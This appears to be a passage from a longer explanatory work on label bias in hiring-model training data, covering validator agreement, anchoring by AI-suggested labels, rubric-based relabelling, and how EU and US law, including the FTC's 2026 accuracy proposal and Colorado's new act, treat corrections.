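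If the three validators share a bias that makes them all misjudge the same 20% of files, their majority vote will be wrong on those files too, and a hundred validators with the same bias would do no better.

A firm that looked only at agreement would prefer the biased team. With two possible answers, any two independent validators agree on 68% of files, while the biased ones agree on all of them. Researchers often report agreement as *kappa*, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If each answer is correct for half the files, the independent validators have a kappa of 0.36 and the biased ones a kappa of 1.

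In real teams, errors are usually partly shared and partly independent. Suppose all validators misjudge the same 10% of files, and each independently misjudges another 10%. A majority vote of three validators is then wrong on about 13% of files. Adding more validators brings that closer to 10% but never below it.

Voting therefore removes random mistakes well but label bias poorly. If three of the invented firm's old managers shared the prejudice behind the 120 rejections, they could reread the files and unanimously confirm every rejection.

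### What a suggested answer does to the person checking it

To save time, many organisations have a model propose each label and ask a person to approve or correct it. This can turn independent errors into shared ones, because everyone who checks an item sees the same suggestion. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who worked from suggestions made more systematic errors, while those who worked without them made more random ones. The paper warns that studies which measure quality by agreement may therefore overestimate it.

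Their own experiment tested how well people catch a machine's mistakes. They showed 2,784 Americans ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participants had to decide whether it was correct. (A scope is a category of emissions, such as those from purchased electricity.) The researchers had in fact written these sentences themselves to control the errors, and experts had already established the right answers.

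The experiment randomly varied three conditions. Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they called a suggestion wrong, while others only had to call it wrong. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could also win a £0.75 bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%. Beck and colleagues then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

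Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. Participants who had to supply the right figure called fewer suggestions wrong, as you would expect if they were saving effort. They missed more errors but also challenged fewer correct suggestions, so their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, the researchers found no difference in accuracy. They still recommend that one group flag errors and another correct them, so that nobody can save effort by approving a bad label.

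Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about their attitudes a week before the task, the sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also challenged more correct suggestions. A firm whose data team checks its own model's output may therefore be using the wrong people, since they probably think well of such models.

Participants' success at catching errors depended most on the type of error. The last column of the table gives the calculated rate at which a majority of three people would catch an error if each person erred independently.

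| What was wrong with the suggestion | Caught by one person | Caught by a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt or mistyped figure | 82% | 91% |
| Figure for the wrong year or scope | 77% | 87% |
| Figure that broke a rule in the instructions | 31% | 23% |

Participants could catch an error in the top two rows just by comparing the suggestion with the table, much as in a record check. The bottom row resembles a rubric check, and participants did worse than a coin toss on it, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. A majority vote makes this worse, because it favours the more common answer, here the wrong one. In one other table the suggestion was correct, but participants could tell only if they knew two different ways of counting emissions from electricity, and 21% got it right.

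Each kind of error appeared in only a few tables, so the percentages may depend heavily on those tables. Trained staff might do better than online workers. Because nobody did the task without suggestions, the experiment cannot show whether the suggestions made people less accurate.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, did make that comparison, though for a simpler task. They relabelled four well-known collections of pictures that developers use to train and test object-detection software. At least 11 people judged what each object was, with a proposed answer on the screen. For a small set of objects, the researchers also collected answers without a proposal. If more people choose "fork" when the screen proposes it, the proposal must be influencing some of them.

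The influence of suggested labels on validators was evident in the image collection Pascal VOC and for kitchen objects in another collection, COCO. It was weak or absent in KITTI, a collection of street scenes. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how ambiguous the objects look and how distinct the categories are. A statistical adjustment removed up to about half of the effect. Job applications include many borderline cases, so a suggested label would probably sway validators more there than with pictures of cars, but this experiment did not test that.

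The relabelling also revealed mistakes that no check of the existing labels could have found. The new labels cover 40% more objects than the old ones in COCO and 60% more in KITTI, mostly things that are small, crowded or partly hidden. In KITTI, the original labellers had deliberately ignored some areas. Objects with the wrong name were much rarer, usually less than 1% of the total. For an employer, the equivalent of an unmarked object is an applicant whose file never entered the data, so a validator who checks the files one by one will not find that person.

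*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that hints from a language model had a negligible effect on people labelling hate speech. Ten graduate students with backgrounds in psychology or sociology judged whether the picture and text in a post were hateful in combination, with three students judging each post. They saw the model's separate verdicts on the text and the picture, with reasons. To test the hints' influence, the same students also labelled 500 new posts without them. Agreement (kappa) was 0.59 with the hints and 0.57 without.

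These figures show that the students agreed with each other about equally often in both conditions, but the hints could still have changed their answers by moving all three students in the same direction. A better test would have been to have the same posts labelled with and without hints and see whether the answers shifted towards the model's. The hints were about the parts of a post, not the final answer, which may have left the students more room to think for themselves.

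After filtering, kappa rose to 0.94 in both conditions. The filter removed 2,593 of the 8,438 posts in the main dataset because the three students had produced no majority answer, and another 276 because the majority's answer differed from the intended label. Agreement was bound to rise because the filter removed the posts the students disagreed about. This may be acceptable for a dataset that needs clear examples, but an employer that dropped every disputed application would lose the borderline candidates, over whom a prejudiced manager has the most discretion.

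### What validators bring with them

Even without any suggestion, validators can share a bias because they share a background. *Crowdsourcing truthfulness* (La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2020) compared expert and non-expert judgments of whether content is true. The non-experts tended to trust content that matched their own politics, even when experts had marked it as false. In one result, which Demartini and colleagues reproduce, Republican voters gave statements by Republican politicians higher scores than Democratic voters did at every level of truthfulness, and the reverse was true for Democratic politicians.

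A panel with equal numbers from each party would offset these two slants, but it would reach the right answer only if they were equally strong. For some slants, no validators lean the other way. Fan, Barlas and colleagues (2022), in *Socio-Economic Diversity in Human Annotations*, asked Americans to label short videos of everyday tasks in households around the world. In videos of people washing their hands, the Americans' labels were more negative for families in Africa than for families in Asia. They were also more positive and more descriptive for richer households than for poorer ones. If everyone on a panel is American, high agreement will hide this kind of bias.

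A large pool of labellers may not provide a wide range of views. Demartini and colleagues point out that in paid online labelling, a very small number of people often supply most of the labels. If 100 people sign up and five do most of the labelling, the views of those five largely determine what the model learns.

An organisation can measure such effects only if it knows something about its validators and has better answers to compare theirs with. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) compared thousands of online workers' judgements of truthfulness with experts' judgements, and estimated how far the workers' politics and cognitive background affected their reliability. For organisations that don't know which attitudes matter, Beck and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of recording validators' demographic details and recruiting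 a large and diverse group.

### Recruiters working with software

One large study suggests that people can reduce the bias of a hiring system, but it examined decisions about candidates, not labels in training data. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Software recommended 100 candidates for each vacancy. The recruiter could look at them first or go straight to searching the company's database of more than 180,000 CVs, which hides names, photographs and gender.

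Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which recruiters contacted the available women by the rate at which they contacted the available men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. To calculate the ratio for the software alone, they assumed that it would contact its highest-ranked candidates for each vacancy, up to the number the recruiter had contacted.

| Who chose the candidates | Vacancies | Women's contact rate divided by men's |
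|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations, then searched | 37,070 | 0.854 |

The recruiters in the bottom row improved on the software. The ratio was 0.791 among the candidates they picked from its recommendations and 0.876 among those they then found themselves. The researchers suggest that the software may have learned its bias from the years when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

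The difference between the bottom two rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because recruiters decided when to use the recommendations. They often based this on the vacancy's industry and how hard it seemed, so the two groups of vacancies may differ in other ways. The ratio also does not measure whether the recruiters chose well, and Jobindex does not know who got the jobs. People do not always have this effect on a system. The American doctors who could overrule the health-spending score hardly changed which patients joined the programme.

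The study is at most suggestive about training data, because a Jobindex recruiter is filling a real vacancy and can search for more candidates, while a validator is usually judging a case that someone else closed years ago and can't add anyone to the file.

### Checking records for replication

A firm that wants to model its managers' behaviour needs labels that accurately record what the managers did. The best people to check these labels are those who know the filing system, such as personnel staff who can tell whether an old code means "rejected" or "withdrew", even if they do not know how to choose a good employee.

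The check could use *blind double labelling*, in which two validators each read the original letter or database entry and write down the decision. Neither sees the other's answer or the label in the training data, so neither can simply confirm an existing answer. A program then compares both answers and the existing label, and a third person opens the file if any of the three differ.

The validators still need a short rubric for labeling ambiguous cases, such as an applicant who turned down an offer or one whom a senior manager accepted after a junior manager had said no. Without one, some validators will record the junior manager's decision and others the final outcome, and the model will learn a mixture of the two.

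Someone should also compare the files with a complete list of applicants, if the firm has one, because no other step in the procedure can reveal who is missing from them.

Agreement between validators is a reasonable measure of quality here, because the original document usually shows which label is correct. Checking is also fairly cheap. Beck and colleagues paid each participant £1.95 for judging ten tables, or about 20p a judgement. At that rate, two readings of 1,000 records would cost about £390. The firm would pay more per file, because personnel staff earn more and old files take longer to read, but it may not need to check every file. If validators check 200 files at random and find 10 wrong labels, the firm can estimate an error rate of 5%, give or take about 3 points.

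Validators who think a decision was unfair should leave its label unchanged and note their concern in a separate column. This keeps the forecast accurate and gives the firm evidence for deciding what else the model may do.

### Checking records for correction

Correction takes more work because someone has to write the standard first. The admissions experiment in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* is a detailed example.

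Isley and colleagues began with the admissions officers' scoring guide, which divided the final score into categories and described what earned each number of points. For each type of document, such as a transcript or a letter, they listed the information officers should consider according to the guide. They also watched officers evaluate applications and joined committee discussions. When a preliminary model's scores differed greatly from the officers' judgement, they asked the officers what was missing from the list.

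After several rounds they had 396 items. Many came from transcripts, 39 from letters of recommendation, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. The items from letters included how strongly the referee endorsed the applicant and whether the referee was a suitable choice. After the language model had scored the applications, the researchers reviewed cases where people and the model disagreed. They don't say how much the work cost, but they say that writing a rubric takes substantial time and expertise and that software can do only part of the work.

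Once a firm has a rubric, it needs validators who understand the job but did not make the original decisions. They should see the information the managers had, but not the managers' decision. They also should not see a model's suggestion, at least until they have given their own answer. The firm can hide names and photographs, but the rest of the text will often still reveal an applicant's sex. As with replication, two people should label each file without seeing each other's answers, and a third should resolve disagreements using the rubric.

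Tim Draws and colleagues, in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop*, propose a 12-item checklist for finding other sources of bias in a labelling task. One item covers whether validators have a reason to prefer a particular answer. For example, if a firm paid validators a bonus for each wrongful rejection they found, they would probably report too many. Other items cover whether validators can see how other people answered, and whether something eye-catching but irrelevant, such as a CV's expensive design, could sway them.

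The rubric should also specify how sure a validator has to be. Bakalar and colleagues show that the right threshold depends on which mistake is worse. If missing a case is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, one should act when the probability is above 1/(1 + *c*). If a firm thinks overlooking a good applicant is four times as bad as accepting a poor one, its validators should mark an applicant "suitable" when the applicant has more than a 20% chance of being good. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Without a stated threshold, two validators who both put an applicant's chance at 30% could give opposite labels because one uses 20% and the other 50%.

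The same formula can reveal a double standard. A validator who accepts people from group A at 20% but requires 50% for group B in effect treats the loss of a good applicant from group A as four times as serious as the loss of one from group B. Bakalar and colleagues adapted *signal detection theory*, a method from psychology, to estimate such thresholds from labellers' answers. The method works only where there is ground truth to compare the answers with. For this, a firm might mix a few dozen files that a panel has discussed at length in with the ordinary ones, though the panel could be biased too.

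Rereading only the files in which the firm suspects a mistake introduces a bias of its own. Suppose validators at the invented firm misjudge 5% of files at random, and they reread only the files of the 420 people from group B whom the managers rejected. They will accept 114 of the 120 qualified people and, by mistake, 15 of the 300 unqualified ones. With the 80 whom the managers had already accepted, group B has 209 acceptances, compared with 200 in group A, whose files nobody reread. If the validators reread every file, they will accept 205 people from each group.

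If a careful reading takes 20 minutes, reading all 1,000 files twice takes about 670 hours. A firm that plans to reweight its records instead of relabelling them can use a sample, because Blum and Stangl's formula needs only the share of group B's qualified people who were recorded as rejected. Suppose validators read 100 random files from each group twice, which takes about 130 hours. In group B they find 40 qualified people, of whom the managers had rejected 24, or 60%. With so few files, the true share could plausibly be from 45% to 75%, which gives a weight between 2.4 and 6. Any weight above 1.5 leads to the same model in this firm, so the sample is large enough.

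Whatever the validators decide, the firm should keep the original label beside the revised one, along with each person's answer and the reason for any change. Demartini and colleagues recommend storing similar information in their bias management proposal. In the invented firm, three entries might look like this:

| File | Managers' decision | Validator 1 | Validator 2 | Revised label | Reason for the result |
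|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | Rejected | Suitable | Suitable | Accepted | Meets every item in the rubric |
| 213 | Rejected | Suitable | Unsuitable | Rejected | Third reader: required licence had expired |
| 214 | Accepted | Suitable | Suitable | Accepted | No change |

With both sets of labels, the firm can train one model to forecast its managers' offers and another to assess applicants. If the table also names each validator, the firm can check whether one person changed far more labels for one group than colleagues did, and undo those changes. Keeping the separate answers is also useful. Penquitt and colleagues recorded the share of people who chose each answer, so a model could learn that some objects are ambiguous, and collected 11 more answers for the hardest ones.

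### Who reviews the standard

A rubric that practitioners help to write will contain their views about what matters, including the bad ones. Isley and colleagues revised their list when its results differed too much from the officers' judgement. Franglen had refined his rules in much the same way, and they penalised non-European names. The method does not prevent such bias by itself, so someone has to ask why each proposed item should count and be able to reject it even if it makes the model match past decisions better.

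The people accountable for the decisions should review the standards, together with some of the people the decisions affect. Isley and colleagues expect that better models will eventually write more of the rubric, but they worry that decision-makers would then spend less time discussing which factors should count. Because that discussion is the standards review, a firm that automates it lets a model choose the standard.

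Validators can supply evidence for the review even if they do not conduct it. Beck and colleagues argue that an organisation should treat disagreement between labellers, and even low accuracy, as a possible sign that a case is difficult or ambiguous. If validators keep disagreeing about applicants with foreign degrees, for example, the rubric probably doesn't explain how to compare them. The sample of 200 files can also show whether correction is needed. If the validators had found that the managers wrongly rejected only one of the 40 suitable people in group B, the firm could train on its records as they stand, and the choice between correction and replication would make little practical difference.

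The people who handle the files also need a way to object to the standard itself. A firm could send their objections to someone outside the department whose decisions are in question, to prevent a manager from keeping them quiet, as happened with William Evans's complaint at St George's.

The review should come before the labelling, because a change to the rubric can make finished labels useless. Validators can reduce the amount of lost work by scoring each rubric item separately instead of giving only a final verdict. If the firm later decides that career breaks should not count against anyone, it can drop that item and recalculate the labels without rereading the files.

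## What the law requires, permits and discourages

Equality law rules out some hiring standards, even if a firm's reviewers agree on them. It also limits how a firm may depart from records it believes are biased. The European Union expects developers of hiring software to look for bias in their data and reduce it. The US federal government has been retreating from one of the main legal reasons to do so. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading business practices, also proposed treating some undisclosed corrections as deception. American statutes have changed much less than federal policy, so an employer that copies prejudiced records can still lose in court.

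### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems, which include software for filtering job applications, scoring borrowers and admitting students. Article 10 governs the data used to train and test these systems, and its duties fall on the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system. A firm that builds a hiring model for its own use counts as a provider.

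A provider must set out its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The invented firm would have to write down that it treats a manager's decision as a measure of an applicant's suitability, an assumption a reader might well question. The provider must also examine the data for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The Act singles out systems whose outputs affect their own future data, as happens when police use their own records to decide where to patrol. The provider must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases.

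The same article gives some support to replication, since it requires data to suit the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will operate. A firm whose applicants are mostly engineers could cite this rule to defend training mostly on engineers' files, but it would have more trouble defending its managers' prejudice that way. If prejudiced decisions counted as part of the "behavioural" setting, the duty to mitigate bias would mean very little, because most bias in past decisions is typical of the place it came from.

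Under Article 10, data should also be as free of errors as possible "in view of the intended purpose". The invented firm's 120 wrongful rejections look like errors if the purpose is to select applicants, but the records of them are correct if the purpose is to forecast how many offers the managers will make. Such a forecast is probably not high-risk if it plays no part in judging applicants. The article doesn't specify a fairness metric or limit how much bias may remain.

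An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the EU's high-risk rules for hiring, lending and education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, a hiring or lending system already on the market by its deadline will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies it. A vendor could therefore launch a biased hiring model before December 2027 without having to meet Article 10, as long as its design stays largely the same. Systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

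### Using sensitive data to find bias

To check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a firm usually needs to know people's ethnicity. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations from processing data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a firm can check for sex and age bias more easily. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems only.

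According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the Omnibus widened the exception in a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The exception now also covers organisations that use AI systems and developers of systems that are not high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists the conditions. Using the sensitive data must be "strictly necessary" for dealing with the bias, and synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for that purpose. The organisation must keep the data secure, limit their reuse and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the use be necessary, but the Parliament and the member states' governments tightened the test.

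The deletion rule makes repeated checks harder, because a firm that corrects its model this year may have to collect the same information again to test it next year. Because the article is about detecting and correcting bias, it probably would not allow an organisation to consult each person's ethnicity in routine decisions, as the American clinic's race-aware scheduling did. The article also does not oblige anyone to look for bias. A developer of hiring software may already use sensitive data for this purpose, but the AI Act does not require it to look for bias before December 2027.

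### EU equality law and bias-preserving metrics

Equality law already applies to hiring models, whatever the AI Act's timetable. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once a rejected applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none.

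Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue from these rules that EU equality law aims at substantive equality, which means removing the obstacles that disadvantaged groups face as well as stopping new unfair treatment. A bias-preserving metric, which a perfect copy of the labels always satisfies, uses the existing gaps between groups as its baseline. A model can therefore pass such a test and still put a group at a particular disadvantage. The employer must then justify that disadvantage, and passing the test does not count as a justification.

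The part of this argument about justification is stronger. A court that saw acceptance rates of 40% and 16% would ask the invented firm for the reason, whatever metric its model had passed, and "Our managers have always chosen this way" is not a legitimate aim. The appeal to the law's general purpose is less decisive because courts apply the definitions of discrimination, and no definition prohibits a metric. A lender with accurate repayment records might be able to justify unequal approval rates.

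EU law also limits how far an employer may go in favouring an under-represented group. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically gave women preference over equally qualified men wherever women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that still allowed an employer to choose a man for reasons specific to him. A model that mechanically fills places from one group until the acceptance rates match could be unlawful under these rulings. Removing a proven error from the records is easier to defend, since it gives nobody a preference.

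### Where disparate impact survives in the United States

American law similarly distinguishes *disparate treatment* from *disparate impact*. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company had required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that did not need them. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination.

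A case under Title VII has up to three stages. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. This last stage matters for models because alternatives are fairly easy to train and compare. In the admissions experiment, for example, the rubric model admitted more women than the embedding model did, and the class it admitted was generally stronger.

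In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints under Title VII, then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. But a president cannot repeal a statute by order, so the order's effect on a disparate-impact rule depends on whether the rule comes from a statute.

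| Field | Source of the disparate-impact rule | Effect of the order and later agency rules |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The text of Title VII | Federal enforcement has shrunk, but applicants can still sue |
| Housing | The Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court interpreted it in 2015 | People can still sue, whatever agencies put in their own rules |
| Credit | Mainly regulations; the Supreme Court has never decided whether the statute covers it | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved in November 2025 to remove it from its regulations |
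| Organisations that receive federal money, such as universities and hospitals | Agency regulations; the statute, Title VI, prohibits only intentional discrimination | The Justice Department removed it from its own regulations in December 2025 |

Employers still risk private lawsuits. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed job applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim that screening software from Workday had a disparate impact on older people. The claim relies on a separate age discrimination statute.

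### When correcting by group is unlawful

An American employer that tries to remove a disparity can commit disparate treatment by doing so. The 1991 law that protected disparate-impact claims also made it unlawful to adjust scores on employment tests, or to "use different cutoff scores", because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This is a serious problem for one of the invented firm's possible remedies, lowering the cutoff for group B from 50% to 40%. If a court treated the model as an employment test, the firm's good reasons would probably not be a defence.

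*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how disparate-treatment and disparate-impact claims can conflict. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was unlawful. An employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and a statistical gap alone does not meet that standard.

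The Court also said that an employer may think about fairness to all groups while designing a test. This suggests that a firm is safer correcting its training data before it scores anyone than changing the results afterwards. It is much less clear how far that protects methods such as reweighting, which use group membership in training but need not use it in decisions.

### The FTC's theory of hidden steering

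The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) raises the question of whether people who rely on a model know that its developer has adjusted it. The proposed statement interprets Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. In December 2025, President Trump told the FTC to explain when that section overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

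According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies promise, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give accurate answers that serve the user's goals. A company that secretly trains its system to pursue another goal therefore misleads its customers. The FTC's example is a developer that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". Mistakes caused by the technology's limits do not count as deception. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a notice "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

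Under the proposal, a company could not defend an undisclosed change by pointing to a state law that required it. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* notes that this applies even when the company is also trying to comply with anti-discrimination law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) advises lenders to consider whether their bias testing and output adjustments could count as "suppressing accuracy". Testing seems less risky than adjustment, since it does not change the model's output.

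The theory is hard to apply to a model trained on biased labels because "accurate" could mean matching the records or matching the facts. If a vendor corrected labels like the invented firm's, its model would match the records less closely but the facts more closely, so employers would get better assessments. The FTC's concern fits historical bias better. If a lender buys a model to predict repayment, and the vendor has adjusted accurate predictions to bring two groups' approval rates together without telling the lender, the lender has not received the product it paid for.

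Kevin Moriarty, a lawyer who advised a previous FTC chair, argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that the proposal is narrower than its rhetoric suggests, because it applies to companies' claims about their models and not to the models' outputs. On this reading, a company may give its model any slant it likes if it says so clearly. Moriarty also sees a weakness in the idea that every AI company implicitly promises an unslanted product. In an earlier case, *International Harvester*, the FTC declined to treat a seller's pure silence as deceptive because such a rule would have almost no limits.

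Both FTC commissioners voted to seek comments on the statement, and the comment period closed on 31 July 2026. On 31 August, the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed, so a developer should check for a later version before relying on any account of it. Even a final statement would only be guidance on how the FTC reads an existing law.

### What supporters and critics told the FTC

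The FTC received more than 300 comments on its proposed policy statement, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. America First Legal, a conservative group, urged the FTC to adopt the policy "in full", arguing that leading models present progressive values as neutral and that a reasonable customer would not expect this from a product advertised as useful and reliable. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also welcomes the proposal as "an important step" but argues that it should cover foreign governments that plant propaganda where AI developers collect training data. Customers can't see that kind of bias either, but it comes from the training data and not from any steering by the developer.

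Civil rights groups rejected the assumption that fighting bias makes a model less accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026) argues that bias in historical data causes inaccurate outputs. It gives the example of tenant-screening software that approves white applicants and rejects Black applicants in similar circumstances. It says a company that tried to fix this software could be guilty of deception under the FTC's theory. That overstates the danger, since the company could disclose the fix, which would benefit landlords who want reliable tenants. But the group also warns that the uncertainty will discourage companies from complying with civil rights law, which could happen even if the FTC never wins a case.

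NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from a consumer-law organisation, accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to address bias as a loss of accuracy. This overstates the proposal, which targets undisclosed steering. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) makes a better argument from the FTC's own test. It argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination, so a model that complies with those laws meets that expectation. EPIC adds that algorithmic discrimination probably violates Section 5 as an unfair practice, citing the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system particularly harmed women and Black, Asian and Latino customers.

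Some of the criticism came from groups that share the administration's dislike of state regulation. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) supports a uniform national policy but says in its comment that the proposal needs substantial revision. ICLE points out that the major AI companies already warn users that answers may be wrong, which makes it hard to show that they promised accuracy. It also believes that the constitutional right to free speech protects much of what chatbots produce, and that competition can punish a slanted product. It cites, for example, Google's quick revision of a chatbot after public criticism. Competition works for users who can see the fault and switch to a rival, but a rejected job applicant usually can't do either.

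Two members of Congress, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Michael Lawler, asked for an exception for civil rights work. They wrote that AI companies "must not falsify facts in the name of fairness" but must also prevent discrimination. Their position is compatible with correcting biased labels, but it leaves open what a company should do when the facts reflect an unjust history.

Both ICLE and Moriarty doubt that the FTC Act overrides state AI laws. The two laws do not conflict, because a company can both reduce bias, as a state law requires, and avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing what it has done.

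### Colorado's retreat

When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI Act as a law that appears to "coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". The complaint was prompted by the 2024 version of the Act, the first comprehensive state law on AI. That version would have made developers and users of high-risk systems take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact, and would have required risk management and impact assessments. Colorado had already repealed it by the time of the FTC's announcement. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the 2024 duties had taken effect.

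Colorado's new AI statute drops the old act's duty of care and impact assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). From 1 January 2027, an organisation must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, such as one about a job or a loan. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain it and the system's part in it. The person can correct false personal data and ask for a human review, which the organisation must provide only as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision and must not simply defer to the system.

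Ordinary discrimination law still applies. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the new act creates no new right to sue but sets out how courts should divide fault between a system's developer and the organisation using it. The FTC objects in its proposal that developers could still be liable for what their customers do. That objection is weaker than it was against the 2024 law, because under the new act developers are generally not liable when a customer uses a system in ways the developer did not intend or document.

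The date when the state can begin enforcing the act is uncertain. The Colorado Attorney General published draft rules in August 2026 and took comments until 26 October, with final rules due by 1 January (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the original act, and a federal court barred the attorney general from enforcing it or its replacement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine gave the deadline for that request as 11 June 2026, but Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) counts it from the end of the attorney general's rulemaking, which would push any ruling into 2027.

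### The two regimes and the 1,000 applicants

Suppose the invented firm has offices in Dublin and Denver, and its groups A and B are ethnic groups. The table shows how the law would probably treat each of the firm's options.

| What the firm does | EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the replicating model, with group as an input | Direct discrimination | Disparate treatment |
| Removes group, but the model infers it from other details and still rejects group B | Indirect discrimination unless justified | Disparate impact unless justified |
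| Removes group, and nothing else reveals it | Lawful | Lawful |
| Rereads all 1,000 files using one job-related rubric | Lawful | Lawful |
| Gives group B's acceptances more weight in training | Defensible with evidence of past bias | Unsettled |
| Uses a lower cutoff for group B | Risky | Probably unlawful |

In the top row, the replicating model treats equally qualified people differently solely because of their group, so proving discrimination requires no statistics. A firm that used this model would be breaking the law in both the United States and Europe, and its only evidence of good faith would be that it had copied its managers' decisions, which were also unlawful.

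In the second row, group B's selection rate was 16% under the managers, two-fifths of group A's 40%, and is zero under the replicating model. American agencies have long treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a warning sign. A rejected applicant in Denver could still bring a claim under Title VII but should expect less help from the federal government than a few years ago, now that its agencies have pulled back.

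The firm can avoid the problem in the bottom row by using a single cutoff of 40% for all applicants. The replicating model gives qualified applicants a score of 100% in group A and 40% in group B, and it gives everyone else zero, so this cutoff accepts the same 400 people as separate cutoffs would. Real scores are rarely separated so neatly, and a lower common cutoff would usually let in some weaker candidates from both groups.

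Rereading the files is the most expensive option but the easiest to defend. It gives the Dublin office a record of how it looked for bias and what it did about it, and it gives the Denver office evidence that it corrected specific mistakes instead of aiming for a quota. Rereading only group B's rejections would treat the groups unequally and would also be statistically unsound.

The FTC's proposal would matter little to a firm that built the model for its own use and made no misleading claims about it. If a vendor advertised the corrected model as a prediction of whom a client's managers would hire, it would need to tell clients that the labels no longer recorded those managers' decisions. It could instead describe the product as a prediction of who is qualified.

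If the model rejected a qualified applicant from group B in Denver, the applicant could ask for a human review under Colorado's new act, and an honest reviewer would see from the file that the rejection was wrong. But the applicant could not use the act to make the firm change the model's score, because the right to correction covers facts about the person, not predictions. The 120 old rejections would also stay in the training data unless the firm chose to change them, and the next qualified applicant from group B would get the same score.
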